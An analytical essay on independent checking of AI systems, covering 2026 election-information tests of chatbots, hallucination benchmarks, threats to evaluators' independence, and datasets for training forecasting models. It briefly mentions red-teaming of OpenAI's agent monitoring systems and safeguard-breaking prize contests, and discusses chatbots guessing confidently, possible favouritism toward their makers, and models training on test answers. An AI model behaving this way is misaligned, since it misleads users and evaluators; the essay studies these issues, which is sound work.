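In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden called for independent evaluators to publish reports on how truthful AI systems are. The reports would give the share of a system's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and show whether it contradicts itself with different audiences. Evaluators would also compare its answers to similar questions that do and don't touch on its developer's commercial interests, to see whether it is more evasive or relies on different sources when they do. Finnveden also proposed an experiment in which people talk to an AI system about a subject and then answer questions on related topics. If they do systematically worse than people who didn't talk to it, the system may be misleading them even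 if each of its statements is true.

In its 2025 design sketches, Forethought suggested a "flip test" for favouritism. A tester might show a model two complaints about a chatbot that differ only in whether they name the model's own maker or a competitor. Repeating this with many complaints would help show whether the model is kinder to its maker. Forethought thinks that factual accuracy may become a solved problem as models get stronger. If so, tests for bias will stay useful longer than tests that only count mistakes. Commercial pressure may also grow. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT and warns that chatbots could suggest sponsored political content.

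Ideally, a rich organisation with good incentives would build epistemic tools, but Forethought acknowledged in 2026 that such organisations may be hard to find. As a compromise, it proposed that poorer organisations with better incentives evaluate the tools others build and publish the results. Evaluating a tool can cost less than building one, and published results might give larger companies a reason to improve.

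### Outside tests before the US midterms

Elections are a hard subject for a chatbot. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

The largest test of the 2026 campaign came from Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the consultancy Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers for the nonprofit from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Researchers took the questions, which covered 63 close races, word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that they would resemble what voters really ask.

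In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and registration, contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into voting on the wrong day. The error rate varied more by chatbot than by question. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

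Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through the developer interface, which lets a program send questions straight to the model. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's replies through this interface with those on the web and found them similar.

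A reader can't easily settle this dispute. The nonprofit described its comparison as internal. Anthropic claimed only that some safeguards "may" have been missing, and no one else knows everything its website adds to the bare model. Testing entirely on the public website would avoid this problem but take more work.

The nonprofit is independent of AI companies, but that does not make it neutral about elections. Some of its test questions were built on attacks against candidates, and all of those attacks were aimed at Democrats. A partial remedy, from Finnveden's essay, is to have many institutions with different political affiliations check the same claims, so that most people can trust at least one of them.

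Other groups tested chatbots on elections that year. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Experts judged over 12,500 responses, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author was one of the experts. In The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots list the races and candidates for an address in every US county.

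| Test | Chatbots | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | 7 | Questions about voting logistics | 13.9% of answers inaccurate or outdated |
| Forum AI, May | 4 | Questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers with a factual error |
| The Washington Post, October | 6 | Voter guides for every county | Congressional district missing 48% of the time |

The three results measure different things, so they do not show that chatbots improved between May and October. An answer about a candidate's record contains more claims that could be wrong than an answer about a deadline.

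Counting ISD and the nonprofit States United, at least five outside organisations tested chatbots on this one subject in 2026. A developer cannot be an outside checker of its own chatbot, but outside checkers can make each other redundant. A sixth test of the same chatbots would have added little unless it covered something the others had missed. One candidate is voting information in languages other than English. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

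### Measuring how often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, measures whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer, which users can rarely see for themselves. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. The models cannot search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

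The company calls its measure the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all the questions. The test's main score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so GPT-5 scored about −10 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the best score of the 36 models, 4.8, because it left more questions unanswered.

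Models were still guessing after a year of progress. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis had revised its questions in the meantime, so the 59% and GPT-5's 81% are not strictly comparable. Both figures also overstate the problem for people whose chatbot can look things up.

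Artificial Analysis is not completely separate from the companies it rates. A Google model graded the answers in the 2025 test, and Artificial Analysis recently launched another test with Google DeepMind. Jackson and colleagues chose the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried, including GPT-5. That reason is sensible, and the paper gives it, so readers can judge it.

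### Whether developers could earn the same trust

If secrecy is the problem, a developer could publish its questions, code and every answer so that anyone could repeat the test. Anthropic did much of this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Its test checked whether a model treated both political sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests that asked about the same issue from opposite sides. A Claude model graded the answers and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed 94% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 96%, so the test did not simply rank Anthropic's own model first.

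Forum AI's results on the same subject were much worse. Its experts found that 90% of election answers from the four chatbots, including Claude, failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Both results can be right, because Anthropic measured equal treatment, and a chatbot can be equally wrong about both parties. Forum AI combined three kinds of fault, so an answer could fail because an expert disliked one source. Readers can discover such differences when the methods are open, but each organisation had still chosen what to measure.

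Publishing test questions also has a drawback, because developers may train their next models on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index on tests that are private or whose answers it withholds, and its test of guessing no longer includes the questions it once published. Readers have to trust whoever keeps a private test. They have little reason to trust a developer that rates its own model on a secret test, since nobody outside could find out whether the model had trained on the questions. Independence is therefore most valuable for tests that have to stay secret.

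Developers could also check one another. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But it also has a motive to exaggerate them, and a few companies that repeatedly test each other may learn to be lenient. They have little reason to publicise a weakness they all share. When Artificial Analysis launched its test of guessing, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so few developers would have gained by publicising the results.

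A user can ask one company's model to check another's answer, without needing a separate organisation to do it. This costs almost nothing and will catch many mistakes, but it works less well when both models rely on the same bad source. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots' errors often came from incorrect information on websites that seemed to have been written with AI themselves.

Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of registration deadlines wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same deadline only 1% of the time. If half of each chatbot's mistakes come from the same faulty websites, both will be wrong a little over 5% of the time. They will usually give the same wrong date, and the user will take their agreement as confirmation.

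Even with a perfect second model, users would learn only about the answers they thought to check. To learn how often a chatbot fails, somebody has to choose a fair set of questions, find the right answers, and confirm that the grading model's grades match people's. A competitor's model can do much of this work for an outside checker, as with the Google model that graded the 2025 test, so the checker's costs fall as models improve.

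Anthropic accepted part of the argument for independence when it gave Petri, its tool for testing models' behaviour, to Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral.

### Whether anyone acts on the ratings

Forethought concedes that most people will never look up how trustworthy a chatbot is. It expects ratings to work mainly through journalists and other influential people, and through developers, who can train a model to do better on anything they can measure.

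If a developer responds to a rating, even a small improvement can help many people. Suppose a million voters ask a chatbot how to vote and 5.9% of them get a misleading answer. If a rating leads the developer to cut that share by one percentage point, 10,000 fewer voters get a misleading answer. A separate checking tool that catches every misleading answer, but has only 50,000 users among those voters, protects 2,950.

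The evidence that developers respond is mixed. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* claims that its research around the 2024 German state elections substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. But AlgorithmWatch was judging its own influence, and two years later Copilot still got a quarter of the American voting questions wrong. After the midterm tests, Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's instructions for handling requests for voting advice. Bot Mutiny's summary does not link either change to a particular test.

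Some problems grew worse while outsiders were measuring them. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). Campbell Brown, chief executive of Forum AI, told Bloomberg that publicity might make developers give news questions the same priority as mathematics and coding (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026).

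Rankings that developers already advertise may be more effective. Avoiding guesses counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis' main index. If Artificial Analysis scores this as 100 minus the hallucination rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would gain about 3 points by never guessing, more than its lead of roughly 2 points over Gemini 4 Carbon. The gain would be smaller if some of those guesses would have been right. But correct answers count for twice as much, so a developer can also rise in the ranking with a model that answers more questions correctly and guesses as often as before.

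Developers have tried to improve election answers by supplying better information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on data about deadlines and voting locations that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. When The Washington Post tested the answers users received, it found significant errors, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both had such partnerships.

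A rating also goes out of date quickly. States United's *AI and Elections* records that around 2 February 2026, during its study, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links, and did so more for election questions than for others. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies. An outside checker may keep its position for decades, but it has to pay for new tests every few months to keep its ratings current.

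### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Publicity influences only companies that care about it, but a law can force a company to accept an outside check and punish it for refusing.

The European Union has such a law. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, which could create paid work for groups such as Epoch AI and Transluce, which already advise its AI Office. However, the Commission can choose whether to evaluate a model, and the Act does not require every developer to hire an auditor each year.

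California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks from a new model. As signed, it did not require them to use any, so a company could comply by disclosing that it had no outside evaluation.

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

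The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. It might still comply, because the government is a large customer and can put pressure on a company in other ways, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. That pressure depends on who is in office. A builder planning an auditing organisation for the next ten years can rely more on the EU's powers than on the Accord, although legislators can change laws too.

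Commercial firms will also want to work for the six rich companies looking for auditors by the end of the year, so a charity that competes for those contracts may do work that somebody else would have done. Audits of internal safety controls may also never cover whether a chatbot gives the right registration deadline in Michigan, one of the facts that Claude got wrong in October. No company has promised under the Accord to pay an outsider to check that, so a charity that does this checking is less likely to displace anyone.

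## How outside checkers lose their independence

The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by 31 December 2026 will come from outside those companies. But each company can still choose its auditor, pay it and decide what it may see. A checker needs several kinds of independence, and it can lose one while keeping the rest:

- Independence of ownership means that no developer owns or controls the checker.
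- Independence of income means that the checker and its staff can afford to displease a developer.
- Independence of access means that a developer cannot keep the checker out.
- Independence of publication means that a developer cannot stop or change a report.
- Independence of judgement means that the checker does not rely on the model it rates to decide which answers are right.

A charity that tests public chatbots with donated money may still use a developer's model to mark the answers, even if it is independent of developers in every other way.

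### Owners and part-owners

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find security faults in their AI systems, such as leaks of private data. OpenAI (2026) said that over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, once the sale was complete, and promised to keep developing the open-source version.

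Promptfoo's customers mostly test their own systems, so its sale to OpenAI matters less than the sale of a public rating agency would. But a bank that used Promptfoo to check whether OpenAI's model is safer than a competitor's would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. The open code gives some protection, because anyone can inspect it or start an independent version, but somebody would have to pay to maintain that version.

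Even a minority stake can worry a company's customers. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the stake carried no votes. But Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who kept a seat on Scale's board. Other developers feared that Meta would learn about their work, and Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

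OpenAI left too, though perhaps not because of the deal. It told Metz (2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*) that it had already been winding down the work because it needed more specialised data. But just after the deal, its chief financial officer had signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale.

Scale supplies data and does not rate models, but a checker that examines unreleased models needs the same trust from developers. If one developer bought part of a testing firm, the firm could lose both its independent ownership and its access to other developers' models, because those developers would have a reason to keep it out.

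A competitor's investment does not always have this effect. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Joe Bak-Coleman uses this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) to criticise AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not bar Goodfire from the role because of it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

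### Who pays, now and later

Transluce, the nonprofit that makes Docent, took no money from AI developers as organisations in 2025. But its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was donated without conditions. Transluce accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest. As of November 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations.

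These rules prevent a donor from ordering a favourable result, but Transluce's managers may still worry that a very damaging report would put more than a third of its revenue at risk. If the donors hold shares in their employers, such a report could also leave them with less to give. The 38% may understate the connection, because Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave.

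Charging fees threatens a checker's independence more directly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, would bar embedded evaluators from taking any payment that depends on their findings. But even a fixed fee gives the developer some influence. Suppose a developer pays $300,000 for each evaluation, and the checker hopes to do two a year for the next three years, worth $1.8 million in total. If an honest but harsh report lowers the chance of getting that work by 25 percentage points, the checker loses an average of $450,000 in future fees, more than the $300,000 it earns from the report.

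The letter's signatories also want evaluators' funding to continue after an unflattering report, and they would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with a frontier developer. The signatories include the heads of Transluce, Meridian Labs and Artificial Analysis. Organisations like theirs could gain work if developers accepted the letter, though its conditions would also restrict them.

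The prospect of a future job may also influence evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) chiefly criticizes the free movement of staff between AI companies, the charities that fund evaluators, and the evaluators themselves. One item on AEF-1's checklist is whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Nobody on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic did, although one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

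Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can trust the arrangement, and none of this proves that an evaluator changed a finding. A four-year ban on former employees would remove some conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know most about how developers build and test their models.

Gray Swan, whose public safety tracker appeared in December 2026, is harder to assess. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 model releases, and the company writes the tests, runs them and publishes every result. That suggests its publishing decisions are highly independent. The tracker's front page links to an independence policy but does not name the firm's customers or investors. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes to people who try to break models' safeguards, and a reader would want to know whether any developer contributed.

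### Who lets the checker in

Outside checkers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or its internal records, whereas anyone with an account can test a public chatbot. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, three weeks of deep access to its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers' full 61-page report stayed inside the company.

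A developer that gives outside investigators access also decides what they can examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of another review, in which two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood investigated a security incident at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

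OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they questioned how it had put together the data and noted that the data was incomplete. They ended up with six days and a broader set of records, which METR believes greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI could have refused to give them this extra access.

Under its standard policy, METR took no payment for the investigation. It did accept free credits for using AI models, and estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth on experiments. A poorer group that refused such credits might have had to run fewer experiments, so rules about what a checker may accept can affect how thoroughly it uses its access.

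In its letter, the Forum asks developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Developers would still decide whether to invite them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if the developer doesn't pay them.

### Who may stop a report

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Epoch had reported scores below 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems. An Epoch contractor complained online that the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier (Fortune,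 2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a fuller account. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch later admitted that it had told only those who explicitly asked.

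OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see their solutions. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This made o3's 25% score much harder for outsiders to trust, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions.

Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model scored much lower on these than on the other problems, that would suggest it had learned the other problems' answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. If a model's true score is 25%, luck can move its result by 12 percentage points in either direction. OpenAI would also still see the problems, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

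Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) promises that, for later benchmarks, Epoch will keep ownership, give all AI companies fair access, tell contributors who is paying, and name the funders when it publishes. Epoch also worried that if it tested models before release, non-disclosure agreements might prevent it from sharing what it learned. It has continued to work for OpenAI, and its list of projects for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data.

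Some cuts by a developer are reasonable, since a report could reveal customers' data or a weakness that criminals could use. The Forum's letter would limit such cuts to a few purposes, including privacy and security, and set a time limit on the process. METR tells readers about the cuts. Its report on the OpenAI incident begins with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

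### Relying on the model under test

Marking the 151,872 chatbot answers collected for the largest midterm test would take one person about 5,000 hours at two minutes per answer. Checkers therefore often use a model to mark answers. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this as common in automated tests. In 2025, Artificial Analysis used a Google model to mark a test of guessing that compared developers, including Google.

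A marking model may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it marks, especially if the same company trained both on much the same data. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the marking model comes from A's maker. If it marks all the correct answers as correct, along with 10 of A's wrong answers and 2 of B's, A scores 90 and B scores 82.

| | Model A | Model B |
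|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers marked as correct | 10 | 2 |
| Published score | 90 | 82 |

Model A appears to be 8 points better, although the two models are equally accurate and nobody has cheated. The problem is much smaller if the checker gives the marking model the right answers, as Artificial Analysis did, because the marking model then only has to compare two short texts. The problem is greatest for questions with no answer key, such as whether a policy summary is fair.

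Choosing a marking model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. The models in the study are now old, so the figure may have changed. If the pattern has continued, better models will make fewer mistakes but will be worse at catching each other's.

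Self-preference is a separate bias, in which a model gives its own writing higher marks than equally good writing by others. When a Claude model graded Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, it scored Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude. It may still have been biased, because a neutral grader might have put Claude further behind.

### What the remedies cost

Donations can free a checker from developers' fees but may make it depend on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is about 96% of the total from donations whose amounts Epoch discloses. Epoch can probably afford to lose OpenAI's business but would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving. Donors may also have interests in AI companies, and Epoch itself invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Transluce,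 by contrast, holds no shares in AI developers.

Public money comes with a government's interests. The US government removed Claude from its own platform for comparing models because of the president's order. A publicly funded checker could face similar pressure, and neither public money nor donations would give it access to a developer's offices.

With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the checkers. Suppose six developers each contribute $2 million a year, and the fund pays one checker $3 million. If a developer leaves over a critical report, the fund still has $10 million a year to pay the checker. If the developer had hired the checker directly, the checker would have lost the whole contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a related body that would accredit and fund evaluators,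 because developers currently either test their own systems or choose who does.

The managers of such a fund need protection from the companies that pay for it. The developers might also all want easy tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company could answer a complaint by pointing to an approval from a lenient auditor.

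With a legal right of access, outside checkers don't need an invitation from the developer. But such a right takes years to legislate, and the people who use it need secure ways to handle secrets. The EU's law gives this power to the European Commission and the experts it appoints, so a charity without an appointment still has to ask the developer. Inspectors with a legal right may still not know which records exist. METR's investigators were already inside OpenAI when they found they needed more data.

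Using several marking models from different makers multiplies the cost of marking, and it cannot catch the mistakes that all of them share. A checker can estimate how common those mistakes are by having people mark a random sample. If the models mark 10% of answers wrongly, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of that. Marking the sample would take about 13 hours at two minutes per answer. Difficult answers would take longer and may need experts, who can disagree.

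Publishing the methods takes little effort. A checker that has to keep its questions secret, as Gray Swan does, can still publish who paid, which model did the marking and what the developer removed from the report. This lets readers allow for these influences but does not remove them. Transluce, for example, is no less dependent on its donors at Anthropic and OpenAI because it discloses them.

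## Collections of resolved questions as an asset

An outside checker needs answers known to be correct, and so does anyone who trains or tests a forecasting system. For forecasts, those answers are the recorded outcomes of resolved questions. A collection of them might keep its value as general models improve, because even a much stronger model needs outcomes to learn from, people need them to score it, and nobody can look up the result of a 2028 election before it takes place.

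The collection has to be large. Suppose two systems forecast events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always answers 70% and the other 60%. The better system's Brier score is only 0.01 lower on average, while luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. A gap that size would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only after about 320 questions.

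### From a news story to a training example

In July 2025, Ukraine's parliament was about to appoint a new prime minister. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had a language model turn The Guardian's report of the vote into a forecasting question. The finished item has five parts:

- The question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July 2025.
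- A line of background explains that parliament has scheduled a vote.
- The resolution criteria name parliament's official announcement as the source and ask for a full name.
- The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.
- A link leads to the article.

A model that finished its training before July cannot know this answer. It receives the question and background, along with up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the vote. It then reasons about them, names a person and states a probability, q, that the name is right. A second model compares the name with the recorded answer, and a program calculates a reward:

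right answer: 2 − (1 − q)²; wrong answer: −q²

The model makes several attempts at each question. Four invented ones show how it learns:

| Name given | Probability | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svyrydenko | 70% | 1.91 | +1.2 |
| Svyrydenko | 40% | 1.64 | +0.9 |
| Another politician | 30% | −0.09 | −0.8 |
| Another politician | 80% | −0.64 | −1.3 |

Training makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning from its above-average attempts and less likely to repeat the reasoning from the others. Confident mistakes get the lowest scores, so over thousands of questions the model learns to give confident answers only when they are justified. Chandak and colleagues trained on news up to April 2025, so they could use a question from July only to check the model during development, but their training questions have the same form.

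### Writing and resolving questions in bulk

In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden imagined some AI systems writing questions about the next day's newspaper, others forecasting the answers, and others resolving the questions once the paper came out. Finnveden's main concern was that the models might not yet be good enough to make this easy.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. The system started with 2,500 news articles and company reports. AI agents searched the web, drafted 14,073 questions and rated each for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later find the answer. Only 1,499 were left after filtering by these ratings and removing duplicates.

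Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro then looked up what had happened. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were impossible to resolve properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

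FutureSearch's system saved labour, but the company still had to wait until January to resolve questions that its agents had written around the end of September 2025. Chandak and colleagues avoided this delay by writing questions from articles that already reported the outcome. Questions written this way can reveal the answer, and over 40% of the ones they selected contained it. A model rewrote these, and a simple text search caught the ones it had missed.

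Chandak and colleagues drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,321 articles and kept 52,183, or 7%, after filtering. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, probably because it had learned to look for hints to the answers. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 with only the hints removed.

More computing power now produces more questions, as Finnveden expected, so ordinary news questions are no longer scarce. Within two years of the essay, at least two companies and an academic group had built systems that generate questions and explained how they worked, so a charity that builds another will probably add little.

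### What models learn from outcomes

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes Foresight-32B, a forecasting model from the company Lightning Rod. It is a version of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained further on questions that AI wrote from news. On 293 Metaculus questions, this training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger and did not have this training, scored 0.211.

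OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model by Chandak and colleagues, had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. But several larger models named the right answer more often.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. After training, the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 69%, up from 65%. Training added only 3 points without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, so much of the gain depended on those tools.

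Mantic's result should be treated with some caution. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran until December. Mantic kept the test questions out of training, but the background research for a training question about November could have mentioned what happened in May, and so revealed the answer to a test question. Another reason for caution is that Thinking Machines sells the service Mantic used for the training.

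Two papers from October 2026 used far fewer events. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, using only the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 outcomes into 3,965 exercises and worked better than using one date per event. The answer the model rated most likely was right on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6%.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained to do its own searches narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Both did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Afifi and colleagues chose questions that the prediction market Polymarket had not settled, and they hid the market price, which scored 0.189. The clearer benefits were that the model's stated probabilities matched how often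 events happened more closely than before training, and that it cost about a twentieth as much to run as Claude.

| System | Resolved questions used for training | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight-32B | 5,120 | AI, from news |
| OpenForecaster | 52,183, plus about 2,000 from Metaculus | Mostly AI, from news |
| Mantic's model | About 10,000 | AI |
| Ye and colleagues' model | 1,028, at several dates each | Polymarket |
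| Afifi and colleagues' model | 2,113 | Polymarket |

A few thousand questions can therefore make a noticeable difference, and a public website can supply that many. More questions still help, since Chandak and colleagues saw continued gains as they enlarged their training set. Difficult questions may be the next shortage, and Mantic expects to need them as its models improve.

Outcomes may not be necessary for training. They arrive late, and a badly reasoned forecast can turn out right by luck. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. They therefore had another model, GLM-5.2, grade each stage of research and reasoning without access to the outcome.

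Chai and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. On 126 Polymarket questions, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.147 over the project. New scaffolding accounted for 0.028 of that improvement, training on examples of the scaffolding in use for 0.031, and the marks for reasoning for only 0.015. The sample is small, but if the method works in larger tests, developers will need fewer outcomes for training. Chai and colleagues still needed outcomes to show that the method had worked.

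### When a model already knows the outcome

Testing a new model on past events is quick, but the model may recall outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them, a problem researchers call leakage.

One proposed solution is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 477 questions. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only what people knew before January 2023 removed 48% of this advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably because political events get more coverage and models remember them better.

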